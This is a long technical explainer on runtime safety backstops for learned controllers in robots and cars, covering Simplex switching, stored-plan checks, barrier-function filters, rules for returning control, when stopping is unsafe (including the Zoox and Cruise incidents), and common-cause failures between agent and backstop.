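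Twenty times a second, the car's software computes a chain of boxes that contains every position the car could reach in the next second if the steering stayed as commanded. If a box touches a wall or a traffic cone, the software repeats the calculation with finer steps, because the boxes are larger than the true set of positions, so the overlap may be a false alarm. If the overlap remains, a safety controller takes over and steers toward gaps between obstacles.

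The car crashed in 93 of 1,440 simulated runs, or about 6.5%. Of those, 53 happened at the highest speed, 1.5 m/s, with the two agents trained by imitation. The researchers eliminated these crashes in later tests by extending the lookahead beyond one second. In 80 runs on a real track without cones, the car never crashed.

The zero is less impressive because the learned agents drove only about 9% to 26% of the time on the real track. Most of the track was less than a metre wide, so a one-second forecast with fixed steering nearly always predicted hitting a wall. The real runs therefore mostly tested the safety controller. Musau and colleagues chose that controller for its simplicity and its record of avoiding obstacles, and did not verify it. They acknowledge that their car could enter a state where a collision is unavoidable.

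### Running a plan from the store

Black-Box Simplex removes the need for a verified backup controller. A planner, which may itself be a neural network, proposes a complete way out at every step, and the decision module checks each proposal before the machine relies on it. One step works like this:

1. The agent issues a command.
2. The planner builds a sequence of commands that starts with the agent's command and leads to a state in which the machine can safely remain, such as a standstill.
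3. The decision module simulates the sequence. If the machine would stay safe throughout, and also while repeating the last command forever, the module stores this sequence in place of the old one.
4. If the sequence fails the check, the module keeps the old one.
5. The machine executes the first command in the store, and the module deletes that command.

The robot's planner might first propose "hold speed, brake, brake". In the simulation, the robot stops 0.75 metres before the line, so the module accepts the sequence. The robot holds its speed, and "brake, brake" remains in the store. Suppose the planner malfunctions half a second later and proposes "hold speed, brake". The simulated robot reaches the line at 1 m/s and crosses it, so the module rejects the proposal and the robot executes the two stored braking commands.

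Mehmood and colleagues prove that this works however bad the agent and the planner are. They call a sequence permanently safe from a given state if the machine stays safe while it executes the sequence and then repeats the last command forever. They show by induction that at every step, the store contains a sequence that is permanently safe from the current state.

- **Start:** The machine begins with such a sequence. For a parked robot, "stay parked" will do.
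- **Step:** Suppose the claim is true now. The module either keeps the stored sequence or replaces it with one that has just passed the check, so the store again contains a permanently safe sequence. The machine executes the first command. The remaining commands continue the same safe path, so they are permanently safe from the new state, and the claim is true at the next step too.

The machine executes only commands from the store, so it never reaches an unsafe state. This argument depends on the decision module's check and the model behind it, but assumes nothing about the agent or the planner. If wind or measurement errors can push the machine off its predicted path, the module has to check every state the machine might reach, so simulating a single path is not enough.

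A decision module that rejected every proposal would also be safe, but the robot would never move. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, about transparency. The agent's command goes through at every step if three conditions hold: the agent never issues a command that leaves no safe way out, the planner finds a safe sequence whenever one exists, and the module accepts every safe sequence. Real planners miss some safe sequences. When that happens, the machine follows its stored plan unnecessarily, so a weak planner reduces performance but not safety.

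The stored plan also protects against slow software. If the planner hangs or the check runs out of time, the module treats this as a rejection and the machine continues with the stored plan. In a simulation of seven robots on a laptop, a check that allowed for measurement errors took about 1.5 milliseconds, and one that allowed for disturbances at every step took about 2 milliseconds. Larger models leave less time to spare. The F-16 simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft, so in the two seconds between decisions the system could simulate at most about 110 seconds of flight for one aircraft, and the planner also needs to run simulations. All of these tests on groups of machines were simulations.

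### Altering the command

Switching and stored plans both replace the agent's command completely. A safety filter looks for a small correction instead. It often relies on a control barrier function, written h, which must not become negative. For the robot, h can be the distance to the line minus the distance needed to stop:

h = d − v²/(2b)

Here d is the distance to the line, v is the speed and b is the strongest braking. At the start, h is 2.75 − 1 = 1.75 metres. The filter accepts a command only if it satisfies

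h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(now)

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. It is the largest share of h that the machine may use up in one step. If h is zero or more now, the condition ensures that it is zero or more at the next step, and so on for as long as the filter can find an acceptable command.

If γ is 0.25, the next value of h must be at least 0.75 × 1.75, or about 1.31 metres. The table shows the robot's state half a second later for three commands.

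| Command | Distance to the line | Speed | Braking distance | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 1.75 m | 2.0 m/s | 1.00 m | 0.75 m |
| Brake at 1 m/s² | 1.88 m | 1.5 m/s | 0.56 m | 1.31 m |
| Brake at 2 m/s² | 2.00 m | 1.0 m/s | 0.25 m | 1.75 m |

The agent's command to hold speed fails the test. Braking at 1 m/s² just passes, so the filter sends that to the motors instead. The filter intervenes one step earlier than the Simplex decision module did, but brakes half as hard. If the agent keeps commanding 2 m/s, the filter lets h shrink by at most a quarter per step, so the robot approaches the line more and more slowly and never crosses it.

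The choice of γ determines how much h may fall in each step. With γ = 1, the condition only requires that the next h is not negative, and the filter would allow the robot to hold its speed for another step, as Simplex did. With γ = 0, h must not fall at all, and the robot would have to brake fully at once.

In the last row of the table, h is still 1.75 because full braking reduces the distance to the line and the braking distance by the same amount. Full braking therefore always satisfies the condition while the robot is moving, and once the robot has stopped, it can stay stopped. This means the filter always has at least one acceptable command, provided h does not start negative. Distance alone would not work as a barrier function here, for the same reason that it makes a poor trigger.

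For machines with several controls, such as thrust and turning rate, the filter has to solve a small optimisation problem at every step to find the smallest correction. *Safety from Fast, In-the-Loop Reachability with Application to UAVs* (Llanes, Abate and Coogan) uses the continuous form of the condition, which limits how fast h may fall and tightens that limit to zero as h approaches zero.

Finding a suitable h is harder for drones. A quadrotor accelerates sideways by tilting, so changing the thrust while it hovers level has no immediate effect on its sideways motion. With a barrier function based only on distance, the filter then has nothing to adjust. Llanes and colleagues instead build their function from a backup controller. At every step, they simulate one second of flight under this controller and enclose the possible results in a box. They set h to the greatest depth the box reaches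 inside a small, verified safe region during that second. The backup controller must remain able to fly the drone, though it may never have to.

In a test of the filter, the main controllers of two 700-gram quadrotors sent both to the same point. The backup controller acts like a set of springs that holds the drones a metre apart horizontally and vertically. As the drones converged, the filter altered their commands, and they settled a safe distance apart. The filter ran 100 times a second, and each calculation usually took 2.5 to 3 milliseconds.

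The main controllers were conventional ones with a deliberately bad target, not learned agents, though this shouldn't affect the filter much. A bigger limitation is that the calculation allowed for at most 0.0001 m/s² of unexpected acceleration, which a light draught would probably exceed. Allowing for real wind would make the boxes larger, so the filter would have to intervene earlier.

In *A ROS Package for UAV Run Time Assurance with In-the-Loop Reachability*, Llanes and Coogan flew a drone on a half-metre circle with an obstacle in its path. For the first 10 seconds, the filter passed the commands through unchanged. It then altered them until the drone had cleared the obstacle at around 20 seconds, and intervened again at around 30. The obstacle's position came from a settings file, so the flight tested avoidance but not detection.

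### Sending the command back

A filter doesn't know where the machine is going. If an obstacle stands directly in the robot's way, the smallest safe correction at each step may be to slow down a bit more, until the robot stands still in front of something it could have driven around. In the Synergistic Simplex design, Bansal and colleagues give the agent a chance to find the way around:

1. The agent proposes an action.
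2. The backstop checks it against its safety constraints. If it passes, the machine executes it.
3. If it fails, the backstop sends the violated constraint to the agent, for example "there is an obstacle at this position".
4. The agent proposes a new action, and the backstop checks that one too.
5. If the second proposal also fails, the backstop executes a fixed backup action, such as braking to a stop.

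The safety argument is that the machine executes either the first or second proposal, whichever passed the check, or a backup action that is assumed to be safe. This holds only if the check never passes an unsafe action and a safe backup action exists in the current state.

Bansal and colleagues assume that the backup action always leads to another state with a safe backup action. They do not state the same for the agent's accepted proposals, so an action could satisfy the constraints now and leave no safe backup action at the next step. The constraints have to rule this out, for example by requiring that the car can still stop afterwards. Black-Box Simplex already meets this requirement because each sequence it accepts includes the backup actions.

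The researchers tested replanning in the nuPlan driving simulator with an obstacle that the learned detector had missed, and the car completed 29 of 39 routes. In a similar test in the CARLA simulator, their earlier design, which can only brake to a stop, avoided every collision but completed none of its 10 routes. The comparison favors replanning because every CARLA run ended as soon as the car stopped, so it could not drive on. The nuPlan result also depended on whether the planner began its lane change before the car entered the zone in which the backstop brakes.

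A general weakness of sending commands back is that it takes time. At 15 m/s, every tenth of a second the agent spends on a second proposal leaves 1.5 metres less for braking. A backstop therefore has to trigger earlier to leave time for a reply, or set a deadline and brake when the deadline passes.

Replanning also requires an agent that can use the constraint. Bansal and colleagues could not test replanning in CARLA because their agent there, an end-to-end network, turns camera and lidar data directly into driving commands and has no input for an external constraint. Developers could presumably train such a network with an extra input, but the quality of the second proposal would depend on that training. The tests also covered only stationary obstacles.

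### Comparing the four methods

| Method | What engineers must verify | Lost performance | Computing while running | If the software finds no safe command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching | Backup controller and decision module | The full backup action, even where a small correction would do | Little with a formula, more with simulation | The backup controller takes over |
| Stored plan | The decision module's check | Depends on how often the planner finds a safe sequence | A new plan and a full check at every step | The machine continues with the last stored plan |
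| Filter | Barrier function and optimisation | Small corrections, but often early ones | A small optimisation, plus simulation if there is no formula | The optimisation has no answer, so the designers must add a fallback |
| Veto and replan | Constraint check and backup action | Little, if the agent finds an alternative in time | A second run of the agent | The backstop executes the fixed backup action |

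Filters are weakest in the last column. Mehmood and colleagues point out that a filter's optimisation problem may have no solution at some step, or that the solver may fail to find it, and that the machine can then become unsafe. Llanes and colleagues deal with this by applying the backup controller's command whenever the optimisation fails. They expect such failures to be rare, because they arise only from an approximation in how the software computes h. Their design is in effect a filter with a Simplex switch as a fallback. Such combinations seem sensible, since the filter handles the common cases gently and the switch handles the rest.

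Sometimes no safe command exists, which is different from a search failing to find one. If someone steps out from behind a shelf half a metre in front of the example robot, no command can stop it in time. The stored plan fails too, because the decision module checked it assuming nobody was there. To keep the guarantee, the designers would have had to include hidden people in the model, which would force the robot to slow down at every shelf.

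Computing time limits the methods in different ways. The filter that Llanes and colleagues built evaluates its safety function at every corner of a box with one dimension per state variable. Their two drones have 8 variables, so the box has 256 corners; 13 variables would give it 8,192. The racing car's reachability calculation runs for as long as its time budget allows. If it has to stop early, it returns a rougher answer, with larger boxes that cause more needless interventions. A slow computer therefore reduces the car's performance first, and reduces safety only if the software misses its deadline. On the real car, the software missed its deadline in fewer than 2% of control periods.

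Small corrections at every step can add up to a large loss over a whole trip. Zongo and Wei's drone filter overrode nearly every command in its most cautious setting. Switching can be less intrusive if the agent is usually right and dangerous situations are short, because the agent then has full control for almost the whole trip. A filter with a low γ, by contrast, would slow the agent near every wall.

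### Giving control back

The most permissive rule for returning control is unlatched: the agent regains control as soon as its command passes the check. Mehmood and colleagues call this reverse switching. It is always safe in Black-Box Simplex, because the agent regains control only with a newly checked way out. Veto and replan follows the same rule, since it checks every new proposal. A filter needs no separate rule because its corrections shrink as the danger passes, until the agent's commands go through unchanged, as they did in the flight around the obstacle.

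With switching, the permissive rule can make the machine start and stop abruptly. Suppose the example robot has stopped 0.75 metres before the line, and the agent's target speed is still 2 m/s. Accelerating at 2 m/s² for half a second would bring the robot to 0.5 metres from the line at 1 m/s, and it could then stop within 0.25 metres, so the decision module returns control to the agent. The agent's next command to accelerate would take the robot across the line, so the backup controller brakes again and stops it 0.25 metres from the line. In one second, the robot has lurched forward half a metre and control has switched twice. Although the robot never crosses the line, a person standing just beyond the line could reasonably feel the need to step back.

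Designers use hysteresis to prevent control from switching rapidly between the backstop and the agent. They make the condition for returning control stricter than the condition for taking it, much as a thermostat turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21. The robot's decision module could take control when the agent's next command would leave too little room to stop, and return it only when the agent's command would leave at least a metre to spare. The robot would then stay where it stopped until the agent chose another direction or the obstacle went away.

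Hysteresis can also take the form of a waiting period. In the racing car of Musau and colleagues, the agent regains control only after its commands have been safe for 25 control periods, or 1.25 seconds. This reduces the instability that frequent switching between controllers can cause, but it also prolongs every needless intervention. If the safety controller drives at about 1 m/s, the car covers about 1.25 metres during the wait. A lap of the real track is about 13 metres, so ten brief false alarms spread over a lap are enough to keep the agent from driving almost all the way round. The waiting period probably contributed to the agents' small share of the driving.

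Phan and colleagues base the condition for returning control on the task. Their simulated rover visits a series of targets and must never run out of power. The decision module sends it back to the last charging station when the battery holds only enough energy for one more step forward and the trip back, and the rover resumes its mission after a full charge. These two thresholds are so far apart that the rover can't switch rapidly between charging and its mission. The mission planner and the navigation software have to switch together. The planner chooses the charging station as the new target, and the navigation software retraces the rover's path, because that is the only path whose energy use is known.

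In the simulation, the rover turned back with 29.07 units of charge out of 100 and reached the station with 0.07 left. The calculation assumed no steering or measurement errors. If the return trip had used 1% more energy than planned, the rover would have run out of power just before the station, so a real rover would need a larger reserve.

Hysteresis does not correct the agent. If the agent still fails to detect the line when it regains control, it will issue the same command again, and a longer wait only makes the interventions less frequent. Neural Simplex is a variant that retrains the agent during operation to try to remove the cause of these interventions.

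## Is stopping always the safe response?

Most of the backstops described so far end by stopping the machine. That response is hard to improve on for a slow wheeled robot on a flat warehouse floor. At 1 m/s, the robot from the earlier examples stops within 25 centimetres. It stays upright without power, and anyone behind it is probably on foot and can walk around it.

In other settings, stopping can do harm. A robot arm that has pinned someone against a table keeps them pinned if it freezes. A robot that stops in front of a fire door blocks the exit until somebody moves it. Some machines also cannot stop safely at all, or must do something else first.

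### Aircraft and legged robots

An aeroplane needs airspeed to stay up, so the closest it can come to stopping is to circle. In a level turn at speed V and bank angle φ, the radius is V²/(g tan φ), where g is gravitational acceleration. For a light aircraft at 60 m/s with 30 degrees of bank, the circle is about 1.3 kilometres across, and all of it must be clear of terrain and other traffic. Circling does little about a collision that is seconds away, so Auto GCAS pulls up instead, and TCAS instructs the crew to climb or descend. A multirotor drone can hover, but only until its battery runs low, and if a backstop cuts its motors, it falls on whatever is underneath.

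The simpler of the two ways to stop a legged robot is to cut its power, but the robot can then fall. A 60-kilogram humanoid walking at 1 m/s has 30 joules of kinetic energy from its forward motion. If it collapses and its centre of mass drops 0.8 metres, the fall releases about 470 joules, more than 15 times as much. If it topples stiffly, a robot 1.7 metres tall can also hit someone 1.7 metres away. The separation formula for industrial robots, which gave 1.77 metres at this speed, has no term for falling. Limp joints would probably make the robot crumple closer to its feet, but designers can't count on that.

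The other way is to keep the power on and step to a halt. In the simplest model of walking, a weight on top of a massless leg, the robot can come to rest in one step only if it puts its foot this far ahead of its centre of mass:

x = v√(h/g)

Here v is the walking speed and h is the height of the centre of mass. With h at 0.9 metres, x is 30 centimetres at 1 m/s and 61 centimetres at 2 m/s. To stop for a person in front of it, a robot therefore has to step toward that person first, and the spot where its foot lands has to be free and solid.

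The guide dog robot Milo stops with its power on and its legs still balancing. On many legged robots, the balancing controller is a trained network, so the non-learned backstop relies on a learned component to stop the robot.

Most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stable without active balancing, according to a report on humanoid standards by the engineering association IEEE (2025). The British standards body, BSI, identifies gaps in the standards for balancing robots in industry. The standard for driverless trucks excludes these robots, the one for industrial robots does not address the risks of a robot moving around, and the one for service robots does not apply to industrial workplaces.

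A new standard, ISO 25785-1, should fill that gap. It covers industrial robots, legged or wheeled, that need active control to stay balanced. In mid-2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft under consultation, so its requirements can still change. Novanta, a component supplier, takes part in the working group. Its *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* gives a three-year timeline that began in July 2025, which suggests publication around mid-2028. Germany's standards body, DIN, lists a planned European version, *prEN ISO 25785-1*, with a start date of January 2026.

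Like the current standard for industrial robots, the draft covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It therefore leaves out humanoids in shops, although people there are less likely to know that a stopped robot can fall over.

### Braking with someone close behind

A car stays upright when it stops, but other people may be driving toward the place where it does so. Suppose a car travels at 13 m/s (47 km/h) and its backstop brakes at 8 m/s². It stops in 13²/(2 × 8), or 10.6 metres. The driver behind, at the same speed, reacts after 1.5 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s². That driver covers 19.5 metres before braking and 14.1 metres while braking, so the gap between the cars has to be at least

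19.5 + 14.1 − 10.6 = 23 metres

Many drivers follow at a gap of about one second, which is 13 metres at this speed. Because the driver behind has barely begun to brake, their car hits the stationary one at about 11 m/s (40 km/h).

When a backstop brakes suddenly, the vehicle behind may hit the car. That risk may be justified if the car would otherwise have hit a pedestrian at 47 km/h, since people in cars have seat belts and crumple zones, but a motorcyclist behind the car has neither. If the road ahead was empty, the backstop caused a crash that would not otherwise have happened.

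Braking more gently would help the driver behind. At 4 m/s², the front car takes 21.1 metres to stop, and the follower from the example stops about half a metre short of it. But the front car then needs 10.6 metres more room ahead, so its backstop would have to trigger 0.8 seconds earlier. If a pedestrian is 15 metres away, braking this gently would not stop the car in time.

A backstop with a rear-facing sensor could choose between full and gentler braking. If the gap behind it is at least 23 metres, full braking would not endanger the follower in this example. If the gap is 13 metres, the backstop could brake at 4 m/s² when there is enough room ahead and at 8 m/s² when there isn't. It still can't measure how attentive the driver behind is. If that driver is looking at a phone and takes 2.5 seconds to react, the gap must be more than 25 metres even with the gentler braking.

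### Hard braking without a hazard

Within four days in April 2024, two motorcyclists ran into test vehicles from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. Both vehicles were driving themselves with a safety driver on board. In its recall filing, Zoox writes that the first vehicle, in Las Vegas, braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it while a motorcyclist was accelerating behind it, apparently to overtake. In San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes approached quickly from behind and crossed from the left side of the second vehicle's lane to the right. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked hard. Claims Journal (2025) reports that the collisions injured the motorcyclists.

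Braking is a particularly bad response to someone approaching from behind, because it takes away room that person needs. A faster follower needs much more room. If the driver in the earlier example were travelling at 16 m/s instead of 13, the necessary gap would be 35 metres.

In March 2025, Zoox recalled the software on 258 vehicles, which it had already updated. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, describes the defect as unexpected hard braking in situations such as a cyclist entering a nearby crosswalk or a motorcyclist approaching quickly from behind. Zoox had told the regulator that in its preliminary view neither fault was a defect, because such situations were unlikely and the consequences minor. It also reported no recurrence after the second crash. But in a letter quoted in IoT World Today's *Investigators Demand More Info on Amazon’s Self-Driving Vehicles*, NHTSA called the risk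 "particularly acute to road users behind the Zoox vehicles".

The filing attributes both events to the "ADS software" (automated driving system) but does not specify whether the main planner braked or a separate collision check overrode it. The difference affects the repair, because engineers can loosen a threshold in a fixed rule but may need new training data and tests to correct a learned prediction.

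Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had a similar fault. According to Vehicle Safety Recalls' *Safety Recall NHTSA · 24E067000*, its 2024 recall concerned unexpected braking when a vehicle or cyclist approached from behind. That notice doesn't identify which layer was responsible either.

A recall of 183 Prevost motorcoaches is a clearer example of a backstop braking unnecessarily, since a person drives the coach and the driver-assistance system only intervenes. Vehicle Safety Recalls' *Prevost Car (us) Inc* reports that the radar sensor may be obstructed, which can make the collision-avoidance system brake unexpectedly.

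Hard stops also hurt people inside the vehicle. In 2026, the news site TechCrunch examined injury reports that employers had submitted to the US workplace-safety regulator. SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* puts the total at 24 or more injuries from sudden braking and swerving in Waymo and Zoox vehicles in 2024 and 2025. Zoox test drivers said that the company's modified Toyota Highlanders were still braking too hard in July 2026. Some of the stops had no visible cause, and BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* mentions others in which the vehicle braked for road debris that wasn't there.

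These articles mostly refer to "the system" without saying which layer braked. The exception is what Zoox drivers call a "nogo" event, in which the self-driving system shuts down completely because of an internal problem, rather than a predicted collision, and the vehicle stops abruptly. BGR does not say which component applies the brakes.

An internal fault doesn't always require hard braking. If the road ahead was clear a moment ago, a car at 13 m/s could slow at 2 m/s² and stop within about 42 metres, which gives a driver behind plenty of time to react. The stored plan from Black-Box Simplex would allow this, because the car would already hold a checked sequence of gentle braking commands when the fault occurred. The brake controller would have to keep working without the main computer, and a sensor would have to watch for anyone who stepped into the road while the car was stopping.

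The injury reports do not show how often any of this happens. Zoox says the injuries are few compared with the millions of miles its fleet has driven in testing. Some of the stops may have been right. One Waymo test driver took 175 days off work after the vehicle braked hard for children in its path. Other injuries had nothing to do with braking, such as when a quickly turning steering wheel caught a driver's hand.

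It is also hard to tell from crash statistics how much harm needless braking causes. Rear-end impacts make up about 80% of Waymo's crashes, against about 30% for human drivers, according to an advocacy group's count in The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries*. Abrupt braking could explain the difference, but a car that rarely hits anything itself will also have a high share of crashes in which someone else hits it, even if it brakes perfectly. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, a review of 78 of the company's more serious crashes, found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. To isolate the harm from needless braking, researchers would need to know why the car braked in each case.

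### Moving again after a crash

On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped, then started moving again with her underneath. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from the investigation reports that Cruise commissioned.

| Time after impact | Event |
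|---|---|
| 0 s | The front bumper hits the pedestrian at 30 km/h, and the software registers a side impact |
| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s | The car begins to pull over and drags her at up to 12 km/h |
| 3.8 s | The left front wheel spins because her body resists the motion |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect to the car |
| 5.8 s | Wheel slip triggers a degraded mode, and the car begins to slow |
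| 8.8 s | The car stops for good, about 6 metres from where it first stopped |

A different part of the software was responsible at each stage. A "collision checker" predicted the crash 0.41 seconds before impact, and 0.16 seconds later the car sent braking and steering commands because it had detected an occupied space ahead. Koopman does not say whether the checker was a separate backstop.

A post-crash rule then set the car moving again. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the Collision Detection Subsystem, part of the driving software, detects an impact and selects the response. The car pulls over after some collisions and stays put after others, depending on where the impact was, who was involved and how severe it seemed. Here the subsystem mistook a frontal impact for a side impact and made the car pull over. In its summary of the technical investigation, Cruise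 adds that a map error contributed, because the software did not recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane.

A rule about wheel slip triggered the final stop. The car had detected only that it could no longer move accurately, not that someone was trapped. Koopman reports that without this stop it might have dragged her for up to 30 metres. The rule worked without a correct picture of the situation, which is a good argument for simple backstops, though it took four seconds from the restart to take effect.

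Pulling over after a crash makes sense because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash or delay an ambulance. FreightWaves' *Why Robotaxis Keep Failing While AV Trucks Take the Slow Road* reports that San Francisco's fire chief had documented 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with emergency responses in 2023. Some had frozen at emergency scenes for up to 30 minutes. Robotaxis obstruct traffic more when a whole fleet stops at once. Koopman suggests that criticism of stranded robotaxis may have encouraged Cruise to get its cars out of the way quickly.

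The industry uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the stopped state that an automated car falls back on. Koopman objects that the term suggests more safety than the definition requires, which is only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. He recommends that the car wait briefly for remote staff after any detected collision, and the timeline supports this recommendation. The staff were connected about three seconds after the car began to move, and their video showed the pedestrian on the hood. A ten-second wait would probably have given them time to keep the car in place. If the connection fails, the car would have to stay where it is.

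Cruise estimated that a collision of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. If each of the 950 recalled vehicles drove 100 miles a day, the fleet would cover 10 million miles in about three and a half months. Cruise said its software update would have kept the car stationary. NHTSA's *PE23018 Close Resume* (2025) repeats that statement and closes the investigation, partly because Cruise had gone out of business.

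In a milder case on 8 May 2025, an e-scooter rider in San Francisco ran into a stopped, empty Zoox robotaxi and fell to the ground beside it. The robotaxi then began to move but did not touch the rider, who had minor injuries from the collision. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), the software could lose track of a person lying next to a vehicle that was stationary or moving at less than 0.5 m/s. Zoox paused its driverless vehicles, changed the software and recalled 270 units.

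The filing attributes this failure to the main driving software. It also mentions a separate, parallel system that detects impacts and alerts remote staff, but it does not say whether that system registered the scooter. Even if it did, alerting staff would not by itself have kept the vehicle stopped.

Both cars were stationary at some point, and the danger came when they then moved. The software had lost track of a person and treated the missing detection as empty space. A latched stop would guard against this by keeping the car still after any contact until a sensor or a person confirms that the space around and under it is clear. Koopman similarly recommends that a car not move until the position of everyone nearby, including anyone who may be underneath, is unambiguous.

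### Alternatives to a full stop

A backstop can do several other things, but each requires information that a simple stop does not.

| Backup action | Where it helps | Extra sensing |
|---|---|---|
| Graded slowing | Someone is close behind and the hazard is still some way off | Distance and speed of traffic behind, and earlier detection ahead |
| Steering | The obstacle is narrow and the space beside it is free | Free space beside and behind the machine, and the grip of the surface |
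| Holding position | Someone may be under or right beside the machine | Contact, and a view of the area around and under the body |
| Staged power removal | The machine would fall or drop its load without power | Balance, foot contact, and the floor underneath |

At city speeds, swerving can take more distance than stopping. During the 0.9-second swerve from the earlier example, a car at 13 m/s covers 11.6 metres, while full braking would have stopped it in 10.6. After the swerve, the driver behind no longer has to stop for the car, but now faces the original obstacle a few car lengths ahead. A motorcyclist may also be between the lanes, as in the Zoox crash in San Francisco.

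Holding position depends on sensors that cover the machine's immediate surroundings. The Cruise car's body blocked its lidar's view of the area close to it. A wide-angle camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified them. A simpler sensor, such as a contact strip under the bumper, might do better because it doesn't have to identify what it touches.

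Engineers have long distinguished between stopping a machine and cutting its power. The electrical safety standard for machinery, IEC 60204-1, defines three stop categories. Category 0 cuts the power immediately, category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts the power, and category 2 leaves the power on after the stop. A legged robot could use category 1 by stepping to a halt, lowering its body to the floor and checking that the floor carries its weight before switching off.

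If a balancing robot takes two seconds to crouch when a stop is triggered, a person walking toward it at 1.6 m/s comes 3.2 metres closer in that time. The robot could also lower itself onto someone who has fallen under it, so it needs downward-facing sensors. If the fault that triggered the stop is in the balancing software, the robot may not be able to crouch at all. Designers can then only limit the damage from a fall, for example with padding, a lower body or a larger distance from people.

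Giving a backstop more actions also makes it harder to verify, since each one adds a sensor that can fail and a choice that can be wrong. Cruise's car could pull over or stay put after a collision, and it pulled over and dragged someone because its software had misread the impact. A rule that always kept the car still after contact would have left some cars blocking traffic, but it would have prevented the dragging. When a backstop can't tell which situation it is in, it should probably use the action whose mistakes people can still correct. For a car that has just hit something, that means staying still until someone has checked, although an aeroplane would have to keep flying.

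## How independent must the two layers be?

Even the best backup action only helps if the backstop detects the hazards that the agent misses. Suppose the agent misses 1 hazard in 10,000 and the backstop misses 1 in 100. If the two fail independently, both miss 1 hazard in a million:

0.0001 × 0.01 = 0.000001

Independence here means that the backstop is no more likely than usual to miss a hazard when the agent has missed it. Now suppose that 5% of the agent's misses have a cause that also blinds the backstop, such as mud on a lidar that both use. The backstop misses all of those hazards and 1% of the rest:

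0.0001 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 0.00000595

About 6 hazards in a million now get past both layers, six times as many as before. Improving the backstop so that it missed only 1 hazard in 1,000 would hardly help, because the joint rate would still be about 5 in a million. Halving the share of misses with a common cause would reduce it to about 3.5.

Designers can turn the formula around to find out how much sharing they can afford:

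s = (J/a − b)/(1 − b)

Here s is the share of the agent's misses that may have a common cause, J is the joint rate the designers want, a is the agent's miss rate and b is the backstop's. In the example, a target of 2 in a million allows s to be about 1%. A target of 1 in a million allows no common causes, so the designers would first have to improve one layer.

### Common causes and hard situations

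Reliability engineers call this share beta. In their beta-factor model, a fraction β of a component's failures disables every redundant copy at once, and the remaining failures affect one copy at a time. If each of two identical copies fails with probability q, both fail with a probability of about

βq + ((1 − β)q)²

With q at 1 in 1,000 and β at 5%, the first term is 50 in a million and the second is about 0.9 in a million. A third identical copy would shrink the second term to almost nothing but leave the first unchanged, so it would add weight and cost but very little safety. Under IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, designers estimate β from a checklist of factors such as physical separation and diversity of design. Values for sensors are typically between about 1% and 10%.

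The model suits identical parts better than it suits an agent and a backstop, which fail at very different rates. In the first example, 5% of the agent's misses is 5 hazards in a million, while 5% of the backstop's misses is 500. The two layers can't share 500 misses, because the agent misses only 100 hazards in a million. When the layers fail at different rates, β therefore has to be a fraction of the more reliable layer's failures.

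Two layers can also fail together without sharing any parts if both perform poorly in the same situations. Suppose 1% of hazards occur in dense fog, where the agent misses 1 in 200 and the backstop misses half. In clear weather, the agent misses 1 in 20,000 and the backstop 1 in 200. The averages are the same as before, about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. But even if the layers fail independently within each kind of weather, both miss about 25 hazards in a million, nearly all of them in fog.

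The two layers can also fail together at a rate below the product of their average failure rates. This can happen when the agent relies on a camera that struggles at night and the backstop uses a lidar, which supplies its own light. Two different sensors therefore usually protect better than two good copies of the same one.

### What the layers can share

| Shared part | How one fault can disable both layers |
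|---|---|
| Sensor | Mud hides the same person from both |
| Power supply | A short voltage drop restarts both programs |
| Computer | An overheated chip slows both programs until they miss their deadlines |
| Clock | A wrong timestamp makes an old position look current. At 13 m/s, half a second of error shifts the car by 6.5 metres |
| Map | A power line missing from the map looks like free airspace to both |
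| Calibration | A lidar turned by 1 degree places an object 50 metres away about 0.9 metres to one side |
| Design assumption | Both teams assume that people on the road are standing up |

Engineers can find most of the parts and data that the two layers share by tracing cables and data connections. Shared design assumptions are harder to find because they don't appear in any wiring diagram. If the people who write the tests make the same assumptions, the tests won't reveal them either.

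The two layers cannot be fully independent. In a car, both rely on the same tyres, road surface and brakes, so if the brakes fail, neither layer can brake. Bansal and colleagues treat working brakes as a standard assumption of Simplex designs, because brake failures involve parts that the backstop neither monitors nor controls.

### When a backstop may use the agent's outputs

Complete separation also has a drawback. The backstop in Perception Simplex detects obstacles with lidar but has no information about lanes, so it sometimes brakes for a car parked beside its path. The learned agent detects lanes, but according to Bansal and colleagues, certification standards prohibit a safety layer from using information from unverifiable learned software. In Synergistic Simplex, they work out when the safety layer could use such information and still keep its guarantee.

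They describe the driving software as a graph. Each function, such as obstacle detection or planning, is a point. An arrow from one function to another means that the second depends on the first, and that a fault spreads along the arrow with a certain probability. The arrows never form a loop, and all of them eventually lead to a single function, such as the planner. The backstop guards one learned function, the obstacle detector. Every other learned function falls into one of three groups:

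- **Independent functions** have no path of arrows to or from the obstacle detector. Lane detection is the main example.
- **Upstream functions** supply the detector with data, for example by cleaning up the sensor readings.
- **Downstream functions** use the detector's results, as a path planner does.

The backstop can use lane detection because the original guarantee covers only the case where obstacle detection fails and everything else works. With correct lanes, the backstop still brakes for every obstacle in the car's own lane. If lane detection fails too, Perception Simplex offers no guarantee either, since a car that misidentifies its lane can drift into oncoming traffic however its backstop handles obstacles.

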